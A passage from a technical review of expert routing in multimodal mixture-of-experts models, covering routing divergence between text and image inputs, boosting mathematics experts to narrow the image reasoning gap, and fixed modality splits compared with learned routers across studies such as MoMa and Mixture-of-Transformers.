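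Better evidence for an effect of phase comes from text-only models, where modality can't affect the result. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* compares pairs of related prompts in the language model Ling-mini. The model used nearly the same experts to read both prompts in a pair. Once it began to answer, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and nothing in the prompts indicated which pairs would diverge. In the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b, the model used nearly the same experts even for a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, until it started to answer the question.

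Most measurements of expert preference in multimodal models use tokens that the model reads, so they may miss divisions that appear only during generation.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The three explanations make different predictions for carefully chosen pairs of inputs. For example, one can show a model the word "dog" as text, a picture of the printed word, a photograph of a dog, and a translation of the word in another script.

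| Pair | Routing by modality | Routing by token type | Routing by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" as text and as a printed word in a picture | different | different | same |
| "dog" and its Russian translation, both as text | same | different | same |
| "bank" of a river and "bank" for money, both as text | same | same | different |
| printed "dog" and printed "fog", both as pictures | same | nearly the same | different |
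| printed "dog" and a photograph of a dog | same | different | same |

The first pair alone can't identify an effect of modality, because turning a word into a picture also changes its token type. (Existing comparisons of written problems with pictures of the same text have this limitation.) The translation provides a baseline:

modality effect = JSD(text, picture of text) − JSD(text, translation)

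where JSD is the routing divergence. If the picture differs from the English word by 0.5 bits and the Russian word differs from it by 0.4, at most a small part of the division needs modality as an explanation. The estimate isn't perfect, since a patch of black strokes may differ from an English word more than a Russian word does.

Translations are useful here because texts in different scripts share few tokens. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) trains small models on Wikipedia articles in languages with different scripts for the same reason. Digits, punctuation and some names still occur in every language, so the testbed's reference router can send them to any expert. The experiment should therefore leave these tokens out of the comparison.

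Researchers can easily match position by placing the word and its picture after the same number of filler tokens, with images first in half of the prompts and text first in the other half. To match redundancy, they can count only patches that contain part of a letter, and compare uniform patches with text that repeats one word many times.

Frequency is harder to match, because raw patches have no fixed vocabulary to count. Matching would be possible in a model with discrete image codes and modality-agnostic routing, such as LongCat-Next. Its developers could count how often each code occurred in training and pair it with an equally common word. The model describes each image region with eight codes, whose combinations rarely repeat, so the count would have to use the first and coarsest code. The codes would also give the purity comparison an image counterpart to word identity, which it currently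 lacks.

If a modality effect still remained, forced rerouting could test whether it matters. The picture of the word "dog" could be sent through the experts that normally process the written word. If the model still read it correctly, the two groups of experts would be interchangeable for that task, even though the router normally sends pictures and text to different experts.

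## Does different routing explain weaker reasoning over images?

Models often fail on a picture of a problem that they can solve as text. *Seeing but Not Thinking* gives an example from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. A 4-foot beanstalk doubles in height every day, and the model has to work out how many days it takes to outgrow a window 20 feet up. The model solved the problem as text. When the problem was given in pictures, it read all the numbers correctly but counted the starting height as day 1, so it answered four days instead of three. The study attributes this gap to the router sending computation to the wrong experts when the input is an image.

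### Reading errors and reasoning errors

The researchers turned the 500 mathematics problems of the MATH500 benchmark into high-resolution images to compare identical content in both forms. They made one version in a printed font, one in a handwritten-style font, and one in the handwritten-style font on a light grey grid. Qwen3-VL solved 92.8% of the problems as text, 89.0% in the printed font, 88.2% in the handwritten-style font, and 87.4% with the grid added.

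The drop is small but probably real. With the printed font, the model failed on 22 problems that it had solved as text, and the totals imply that it solved only 3 that it had failed as text. Random variation would produce about as many changes in each direction.

GPT-5.2 then sorted the failures specific to images into reading errors and reasoning errors. It classified 15 of 22, 19 of 26 and 20 of 29 (68% to 73%) as reasoning errors. These samples are small, and GPT-5.2 had to infer from the written answer what the model had read. It may have counted a misread symbol as a reasoning error if the answer never quoted the symbol.

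Accuracy fell slightly in all three versions when the model was told to transcribe the image before solving the problem. But this doesn't rule out reading as the cause. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave the dense model Qwen3-VL-8B images of grade-school problems from the GSM8K benchmark. It scored 18.0% when it had to transcribe and solve in one answer, but 94.8% when it received its own transcription as a new text prompt.

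### Shared digits and separate experts

If image vectors didn't carry meaning in a form that later layers could use, routing would hardly matter. The researchers checked this with a picture of a digit followed by a sum in text, such as a picture of "3" followed by "+ 2 =". At one layer, they changed the vector h of each image token to

h′ = h − h_source + h_target

where h_source and h_target are vectors for the two digits, taken from text prompts. Replacing 3 with 6 should change the answer from 5 to 8. Over 100 tests, the swap worked more than 90% of the time in layers 8 to 42 of the model's 48, but much less often in the first and last layers.

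So the middle layers can use a text vector for a digit at an image position. The researchers think the late decline comes from the model having already settled on its answer. Alternatively, the digit's identity may have moved from the image tokens to the text tokens by then, as happens in other adapter models. Digits are an easy case, and the researchers acknowledge that shapes and spatial relations may be shared less well.

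Next, the researchers located two groups of experts. The visual experts, which are more active on images of the instructions than on the same instructions as text, were mostly in the early and final layers. The mathematics experts, whose activation rate was at least 30 percentage points higher on GSM8K than on general instructions, were mostly in layers 6 to 42, with little overlap between the two groups. These "middle layers" make up 77% of the network. Some of the mathematics experts may only process digits, as may some of the experts that ExpertLens labels mathematical.

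### Routing divergence and accuracy

The routing divergence between the text and image versions of the MATH500 problems was high in the early and final layers and lower in between. The three image versions had almost the same divergence at both ends of the network, but in the middle layers the versions with lower accuracy had higher divergence. The study concludes from this that images fail to activate enough of the mathematics experts in those layers, and calls this "routing distraction".

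Results from three image versions are very weak evidence for a correlation. Chance would put them in the predicted order one time in six, and each version differs from the next by only four solved problems. The images also become harder to read from the first version to the third, which could separately change the routing and lower the accuracy. Handwritten-style fonts reduce accuracy in dense models too. In *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), changing the font from Arial to a handwritten style lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on general-knowledge questions from 68.5% to 64.5%.

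The evidence for a similar pattern across languages is stronger. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared how four language models routed translated sentences and their English originals. Routing again diverged least in the middle layers, and within those layers it diverged more for languages the models understood less well. The correlation between this divergence and reading comprehension was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE, and between −0.40 and −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b, where it was weakest. This makes routing distraction more plausible, but a lack of training data in a language could cause both the unusual routing and the poor comprehension.

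The divergence for images also covers only the prompt, while the model does much of its reasoning as it writes the answer. To test which positions need experts, Ge and colleagues switched off every routed expert at either the image tokens or the text tokens. On five sets of questions about images, Qwen3-VL lost 3 points without routed experts at image positions and 45 without them at text positions. Kimi-VL lost 2 and 37 points. If these models do almost as well without routed experts at image positions, sending image tokens to the wrong experts shouldn't lower their scores much.

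Reading text in images is an exception. Without experts at image positions, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on questions about text in photographs fell by 10 points. MATH500 images consist of text, so their routing could matter, but this result suggests that it would cause reading errors rather than reasoning errors. But Ge and colleagues mostly used questions with short answers, so their test doesn't measure how much a long calculation depends on those experts.

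The hypothesis may work better for the text tokens in the model's answer. The model might use different experts to answer a problem given as an image than to answer the same problem given as text. Both answers are text, so token modality couldn't explain a difference in routing between them. Comparing routing during the answers would test the hypothesis more directly than comparing it during the prompts.

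### Boosting the reasoning experts

To test the hypothesis causally, the researchers raised the router scores of the relevant experts during inference:

r_i′ = r_i + λ s(r)

where r_i is expert i's score, s(r) is the standard deviation of all the scores in that layer, and λ sets the strength. They used a λ of 0.5 for Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, and 0.2 for Llama 4 Scout. If the scores in a Qwen3-VL layer followed a normal distribution, an expert would need to be about 1.5 standard deviations above average to be among the 8 selected out of 128. With the boost, 1.0 would be enough.

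They used 20 text examples, such as the original text of the problems, to choose the experts for each benchmark. For comparison, they boosted the same number of random experts in each layer. In another version, they forced the chosen experts' scores to be the highest in the layer. The table shows average accuracy over six benchmarks, all with image input.

| Model | Unchanged | Random experts boosted | Chosen experts forced to the top | Chosen experts boosted |
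|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 59.24 | 56.25 | 56.42 | 60.72 |
| Kimi-VL | 28.65 | 27.84 | 29.38 | 31.01 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47.93 | 47.14 | 44.68 | 49.10 |

The largest gain from the boost was 3.17 points, for Kimi-VL on MathVerse, a benchmark of mathematics problems with diagrams. Several of the other gains amount to very few questions. Qwen3-VL's 2.15-point gain in chemistry is two questions out of 93, and its 1.16-point gain in physics is one out of 86. Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Scout improved on all six benchmarks, which is more convincing evidence.

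Most of the gap between text and images remains, though. On the handwritten version of MATH500, the boost raised Qwen3-VL's score from 88.20% to 89.42%, closing about 27% of the gap to its text score of 92.8%. The gains may also be somewhat inflated, because the study compared different layer ranges on the same benchmarks it used to measure the gains. Kimi-VL's average gain of 2.36 points came from a boost that included its earliest layers. Boosting only the middle layers, where the hypothesis places the problem in Qwen3-VL, produced a gain of 1.17 points.

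### Would the boost help with text too?

The random control shows that disturbing the router isn't enough to improve accuracy, but it is a weak control because a random expert usually has a low score. Boosting it either changes little or displaces an expert with a higher score. The chosen experts, by contrast, are already active on many of the relevant tokens. A fairer control would boost experts that are just as active but not specific to the subject.

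In a second, more informative comparison, the researchers chose experts using GSM8K's arithmetic problems instead of MathVerse's own text. Qwen3-VL's gain on MathVerse fell from 1.91 points to 0.25, and Llama 4 Scout's gain of 1.02 became a loss of 1.01. The choice of experts therefore matters, but it would also matter if boosting the right experts helped with mathematics whether the problem came as an image or as text.

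There is reason to suspect such a general benefit. *C3PO* (2025) reports that routers in language models often choose poor combinations of experts for difficult or unfamiliar problems, so better routing can help even without images. Qwen3-VL also gained 1.91 points on MathVerse, where it already scored higher with images (69.29%) than with text alone (67.26%), so this gain isn't evidence that the boost closes a gap between text and images. The higher score with images doesn't prove that the model's routing was good, though, because the text version leaves out some of the information in the diagrams.

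The missing control is to boost the same experts while the model solves the problems as text. Bandarkar and colleagues ran the equivalent test for languages. When they boosted experts that three models used for mathematics in English, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 2.6 points on average in other languages but fell by 0.4 to 2.4 points in English. Routing distraction predicts this pattern. Their results for medical questions are less clear, because Qwen3 gained 0.7 points in English and 0.9 in the other languages.

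Nobody appears to have replicated the image experiment independently. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026), a study of related interventions in language models, suggests that the results may not carry over to every architecture. Promoting experts associated with religion had 3.2 times the effect of a random control in Qwen1.5-MoE, but no effect in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The size of such effects also depends on how much weight a model gives its selected experts, so Kimi-VL's larger gain doesn't show that it is more affected by routing distraction than the other two models.

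### The same gap in dense models

Dense models have no router, but they also reason worse over images. In *Seeing Isn't Enough*, Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026) tested four dense models on MATH500, presenting the problems as text, as printed images and with the model's own transcription of each image.

| Dense model | Text | Image | Own transcription |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1 | 37.3 | 44.7 |
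| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 39.9 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 | 58.3 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5 | 70.9 | 76.4 |

Qwen3-VL-8B, a dense model, loses 4.7 points, slightly more than the 3.8 that its mixture-of-experts relative loses with a printed font. The dense model's score with its own transcription shows that it can read the problems well enough to solve them. Larger dense models have the same weakness. For example, Gemma 4 31B fell from 76.1% to 66.0% on graduate-level science questions. Routing distraction can't explain the losses in dense models, because they have no experts to route between.

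Lau and colleagues propose that image vectors don't sufficiently activate the directions the model uses for reasoning over text. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B by reinforcement learning on images of problems it had solved only as text. They then inserted the trained model's image representations into the original model, which raised its accuracy on MATH500 images from 70.9% to 75.2%, almost its score on text. Better image representations can therefore close most of the gap in dense models. This fits the gains Nikankin and colleagues got by moving late image vectors into earlier layers.

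Sun and colleagues found a simpler cause in their tests. Models often skipped the reasoning when the problem was an image. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 618 characters in response to text and 32 in response to images. Fine-tuning it on images of problems, paired with its own solutions to the text versions, raised its accuracy on GSM8K images from 30.7% to 92.7%. *TokenSwap* (2026), which replaces individual words with pictures, also finds a smaller gap between text and images in models trained to reason.

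But short answers can't explain every case. Lau and colleagues still found a gap after checking for differences in answer length, and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B got the beanstalk problem wrong despite working through it step by step. It would be useful to know whether boosting the mathematics experts makes answers longer, since that alone could raise accuracy.

Routing could still make the gap larger in mixture-of-experts models. On VISTA-Bench, which compares questions as text and as images of text, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B lost 15.9 points and the dense Qwen3-VL-8B lost 6.7. InternVL3.5-30B-A3B lost 10.8 points and the dense InternVL3.5-8B lost 9.1, a much smaller difference. *Melange* (2026), a benchmark for social bias, gives conflicting results. In one pair of models from the same release, the fairness score fell by 0.414 in the mixture-of-experts model and by 0.137 in the dense one. Among the InternVL3.5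 models, the dense 38B model lost 0.525, the most of any model tested, while the mixture-of-experts model lost 0.132.

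## Is it better to assign experts by modality or let the router decide?

Routers often divide experts partly by modality even when no rule requires it. If this division were the only useful thing they learned, a fixed rule sending image tokens to one group of experts and text tokens to another should work just as well. If a learned router does better, it must be gaining from something else, such as experts that serve both modalities or an uneven allocation of experts. If the fixed rule does better, the router probably failed to find a good division.

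These inferences require models of equal size, because a larger pool of experts usually performs better even with the same computation per token. Comparing two experts assigned by modality with eight chosen by a learned router therefore tests size as well as routing.

### Four text experts and four image experts

*MoMa* adds experts to Chameleon's design. A fixed rule sends each token to the text or image group by modality, and a learned router assigns tokens to experts within each group. Each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it, whereas most mixture-of-experts models send each token to the experts that score highest for that token. If a batch has 500 text tokens and 500 image tokens, and each group has four experts, each expert takes 125 tokens from its group. This balances the load without an extra loss, but one token may go to two experts and another to none.

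The method also causes a problem during generation, because an expert's choice of tokens depends on the whole batch, including later tokens that the model hasn't generated yet. After the main training, the researchers therefore trained small auxiliary routers to predict from a token's own vector whether an expert would have chosen it.

The models in the main test use as much compute per token as a dense model with 1.4 billion parameters, and they trained on over 1 trillion tokens. The table shows how many times less compute they needed to reach the dense model's training loss.

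| Experts per layer | Overall | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mixed | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 4 text and 4 image | 3.7 | 2.6 | 5.2 |

Both versions have eight experts per layer and about 7.1 billion parameters in total, and both use the same training data. The fixed split performs better overall because it does much better on images, though it does slightly worse than the mixed experts on text.

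Even in this well-matched comparison, the two designs can divide computation differently between text and images. The fixed split guarantees each modality 500 places, while in the mixed pool text and image tokens compete for the same 1,000. If text tokens filled 600 of them, text would receive more computation than images, which alone could produce better text and worse images. Counting the places each modality filled would show whether this happened.

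The fixed split is also slower to run. In versions matched to a 435-million-parameter dense model, the split processed 17% fewer tokens per second than the dense model, while the mixed experts processed 9% fewer. If the slowdown is similar at the larger size, the split's 23% lead in compute shrinks to about 12% in training time. Its speed also depends on the data. If the ratio of text to image tokens doesn't match the ratio of text to image experts on every processor, some processors sit idle while others finish.

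Overall loss was similar whether the model had seven text experts and one image expert, six and two, or four and four. The six-and-two split did slightly better, but the researchers preferred four and four because it suited their data mixture.

### One expert per modality against eight learned ones

Shukor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they compared their eight-expert model with learned routing to one that has a single feed-forward network for image tokens and another for text tokens. Across model sizes and training lengths, learned routing gave a clearly lower loss on captions and on documents that mix text with images.

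The two designs have the same number of active parameters, since every token passes through one feed-forward network per layer. But the learned version has four times as many feed-forward weights in total, so the result doesn't show whether learned routing beats a fixed split of the same size. To test that, Shukor and colleagues would have needed a model with four text experts and four image experts.

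The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, because *MoMa* also includes a version with one expert per modality. The table gives perplexity on held-out data (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better).

| What the model predicts | Dense | 1 text, 1 image | 8 mixed | 4 text, 4 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption of a picture (COCO) | 21.7 | 21.9 | 18.9 | 20.9 |
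| Answer about a picture (VQAv2) | 20.0 | 19.8 | 18.9 | 19.8 |
| Text in web documents | 14.3 | 13.8 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Image codes in web documents | 64.7 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 55.8 |
| Image codes for a caption (COCO) | 458.3 | 416.7 | 426.5 | 392.5 |

Eight mixed experts beat one expert per modality in all three text rows, just as Shukor and colleagues found. Their models predict only text, so their study has no results to compare with the last two rows, where the four-and-four split does best. In the text rows, the mixed experts also beat the equally large four-and-four split, but not on text accompanying stock photographs, where their perplexity was 33.7 and the split's was 10.5. On eight text-only reasoning tests, the mixed experts averaged 54.8% and the split 54.2%.

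So learned routing may be better for predicting text, and separation better for predicting images. This would explain both results, but it's only a hypothesis, because the studies also differ in image format, balancing, and whether tokens choose experts or experts choose tokens. Separation can also help with text output, as Brown and colleagues found with image-only branches, although they didn't compare these branches with a learned router.

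*Long-Tailed Distribution-Aware Router For Mixture-of-Experts in Large Vision-Language Model* (2025) reports a small test on MoE-LLaVA, an adapter model with four experts per layer, two of them active. Reserving two experts for vision and two for language, with one active from each group, brought no improvement. Doubling the number of experts by halving their size made the split version worse. However, if every token uses one expert from each group, this split is much looser than MoMa's.

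### Separating the attention weights too

A fixed split can extend beyond the feed-forward networks. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Transformers*, gave each modality its own normalisation and attention matrices as well. A token's query, for example, is

q_i = W_Q^{m(i)} x_i

where m(i) is the token's modality, so image and text tokens use different matrices W_Q. All tokens still attend to each other, and the computation per token is the same as in a dense model. The researchers chose this design partly because text, image and speech vectors formed separate clusters in a dense model with Chameleon's architecture, even though all three used the same weights.

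With 7 billion active parameters and Chameleon's data, Mixture-of-Transformers matched the dense model's validation losses with 55.8% of the compute. It needed 34.8% of the training steps to match the dense model's training loss on images. A model with four mixed experts had more parameters in total, but at this size it was barely better than the dense model on images. On text, it did about as well as Mixture-of-Transformers or slightly worse.

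The larger model did worse, which is evidence that size isn't the only thing that matters. But the four-expert model may be a poor example of learned routing. Its experts choose tokens, as in MoMa, and Liang and colleagues kept this method during evaluation. They acknowledge that the scores could be too good, because the router can use information from future tokens, or too bad, because the method works poorly on data unlike the training mixture. On speech, the four-expert model had a lower training loss than the dense model but did worse on held-out recordings, which suggests that the second problem is real.

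The Mixture-of-Transformers paper also tested a hybrid version of its architecture, with learned routing among four text experts and a single feed-forward network for images. Text performance improved and image generation didn't get worse. This agrees with MoMa, where a single image expert nearly matched eight mixed experts on image loss, but a single text expert fell well short of them on text.

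### Learned routing with hundreds of experts

*Beyond Language Modeling* compares the designs step by step, using perplexity on text and a score from 0 to 1 for how well generated images follow a detailed prompt. Replacing one shared feed-forward network with separate ones for text and images cut perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13 and raised the image score from 0.45 to 0.47. Changing the image encoder to SigLIP 2 then brought perplexity to 15.06 and the image score to 0.57. With that encoder, learned experts reached a perplexity of 12.49 and an image score of 0.63, better than both the separate networks and Mixture-of-Transformers.

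All these models trained on the same data with the same amount of computation, but their sizes differ widely. The model with one shared network has 1.5 billion parameters and the model with separate networks has 2.3 billion, so the first improvement could come from extra capacity as well as separation. The paper's standard model with learned experts has 13.5 billion. Mixture-of-Transformers can have at most about 3 billion, because it holds two copies of most of the weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

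In the paper's experiments, increasing the pool from 32 to 1,008 experts, with 16 active per token, steadily improved both text and image generation. The 32-expert model is the same size as the model with separate networks, at 2.3 billion parameters, but their results aren't directly comparable because the researchers trained them in different series of runs.

The size of each expert may also explain why learned routing did so much better in *Beyond Language Modeling* than in Liang and colleagues' tests. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, splitting the same capacity into smaller experts improved image generation until there were four times as many experts, and text until there were 16 times as many. A model with four large experts gives the router far fewer combinations of experts to choose from.

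The paper argues that developers can't easily know in advance how much capacity each modality needs, and that a router can learn this during training. Language and images scale differently, which gives the argument some support, although the exponents for the best model size are closer together in mixture-of-experts models (0.41 and 0.36) than in dense models. But a fixed split can also give modalities unequal capacity, and in MoMa the choice of allocation made little difference to the overall loss.

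| Study | Fixed split | Learned routing | Total parameters | Better on text | Better on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MoMa* | 4 text and 4 image experts | 8 experts | equal | learned, mostly | fixed |
| Shukor and colleagues | 1 text and 1 image expert | 8 experts | learned is larger | learned | not tested |
| Liang and colleagues | separate weights throughout | 4 experts | learned is larger | close | fixed |
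| *Beyond Language Modeling* | separate feed-forward networks, or separate weights throughout | typically 256 experts | learned is much larger | learned | learned |

Of the four studies, only MoMa compares models with the same total number of parameters, and its result depends on the modality being predicted. None of the four compares a fixed split with learned routing at equal size and with many small experts. A good test would take the split between modalities that a trained router learned in each layer and impose it as a fixed rule on a new model of the same size. If the new model performed as well as the original, separation by modality would account for most of what the router had learned.

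### Reserving some experts and sharing others

Some designs fix only part of the routing. *Beyond Language Modeling* again has the most closely matched test, comparing three versions that each have 256 experts, with 16 active per token.

| Always-active experts | Text perplexity | Perplexity on unfamiliar text | Image generation score (GenEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.802 | 27.392 | 0.360 |
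| One for all tokens | 14.794 | 27.249 | 0.364 |
| One for text tokens and one for image tokens | 14.785 | 27.161 | 0.367 |

One always-active expert per modality gives the best results, but it lowers text perplexity by only 0.1%, compared with the 5% reduction from separate feed-forward networks in the dense model. A learned router may therefore already provide most of the benefit of separation. The differences are small enough to be chance, although the order is the same in every column.

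Lou, Yang and You (2026), in *MoST*, reserved far more. They adapted DeepSeek-V2 Lite, a language model with experts, to speech. Half of its routed experts became text experts and the other half audio experts, simply according to their position in the list. The router still scores every expert, but a mask removes those reserved for the other modality:

s′ = softmax(Wh) ⊙ M

where h is the token's vector, W is the router matrix, and M is 1 for permitted experts and 0 for the rest. The token uses the permitted experts with the highest scores. The model also has a shared block, so text and audio still have some feed-forward weights in common.

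After 10,000 training steps, this model did better on speech recognition, speech synthesis, a spoken-word test and spoken questions than a model with ordinary routing and the same number of routed experts. It also beat a version without the shared block, but that result is harder to interpret because removing the block also removes parameters that every token used.

The advantage over ordinary routing may be specific to adapting a text-trained model. The router had not been trained on audio, so reserving experts for audio could greatly reduce what it has to learn in a short training run. The split would hurt performance on text, because a text token can no longer use, on average, half of the experts it used before. All the tasks in this comparison involve speech, so they don't measure that loss. Lou and colleagues describe the half-and-half division as a simple starting point and suggest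 grouping experts by what they already do.

They also report lower routing entropy than with ordinary routing, which they take as a sign of specialisation. Part of the reduction comes from the mask, because a token that can reach only half of the experts has a maximum routing entropy one bit lower, whatever the experts have learned.

Soft designs encourage experts to favour one modality without forbidding any route. *SMAR* (2025) controls the strength of this preference to preserve language ability while a model learns to process images. *SMoES* (Bo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies the strength of the guidance by layer, since image and text tokens mix to different degrees at different depths. It also groups experts and adds a training term based on the mutual information between group and modality. In four vision-language models, average performance rose by 0.9% on multimodal tasks and 4.2%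 on text-only tasks.

A similar term slightly lowered accuracy in LIMoE. The difference may come from LIMoE's contrastive training, or from Bo and colleagues' use of groups and layer-dependent guidance. Large models spread their experts over many processors, and the groups also reduce the data sent between processors if tokens of one modality mostly stay within one group. Bo and colleagues measured 56.1% less of this communication and 12.3% higher throughput, so a developer might want some separation by modality even if it didn't improve accuracy.
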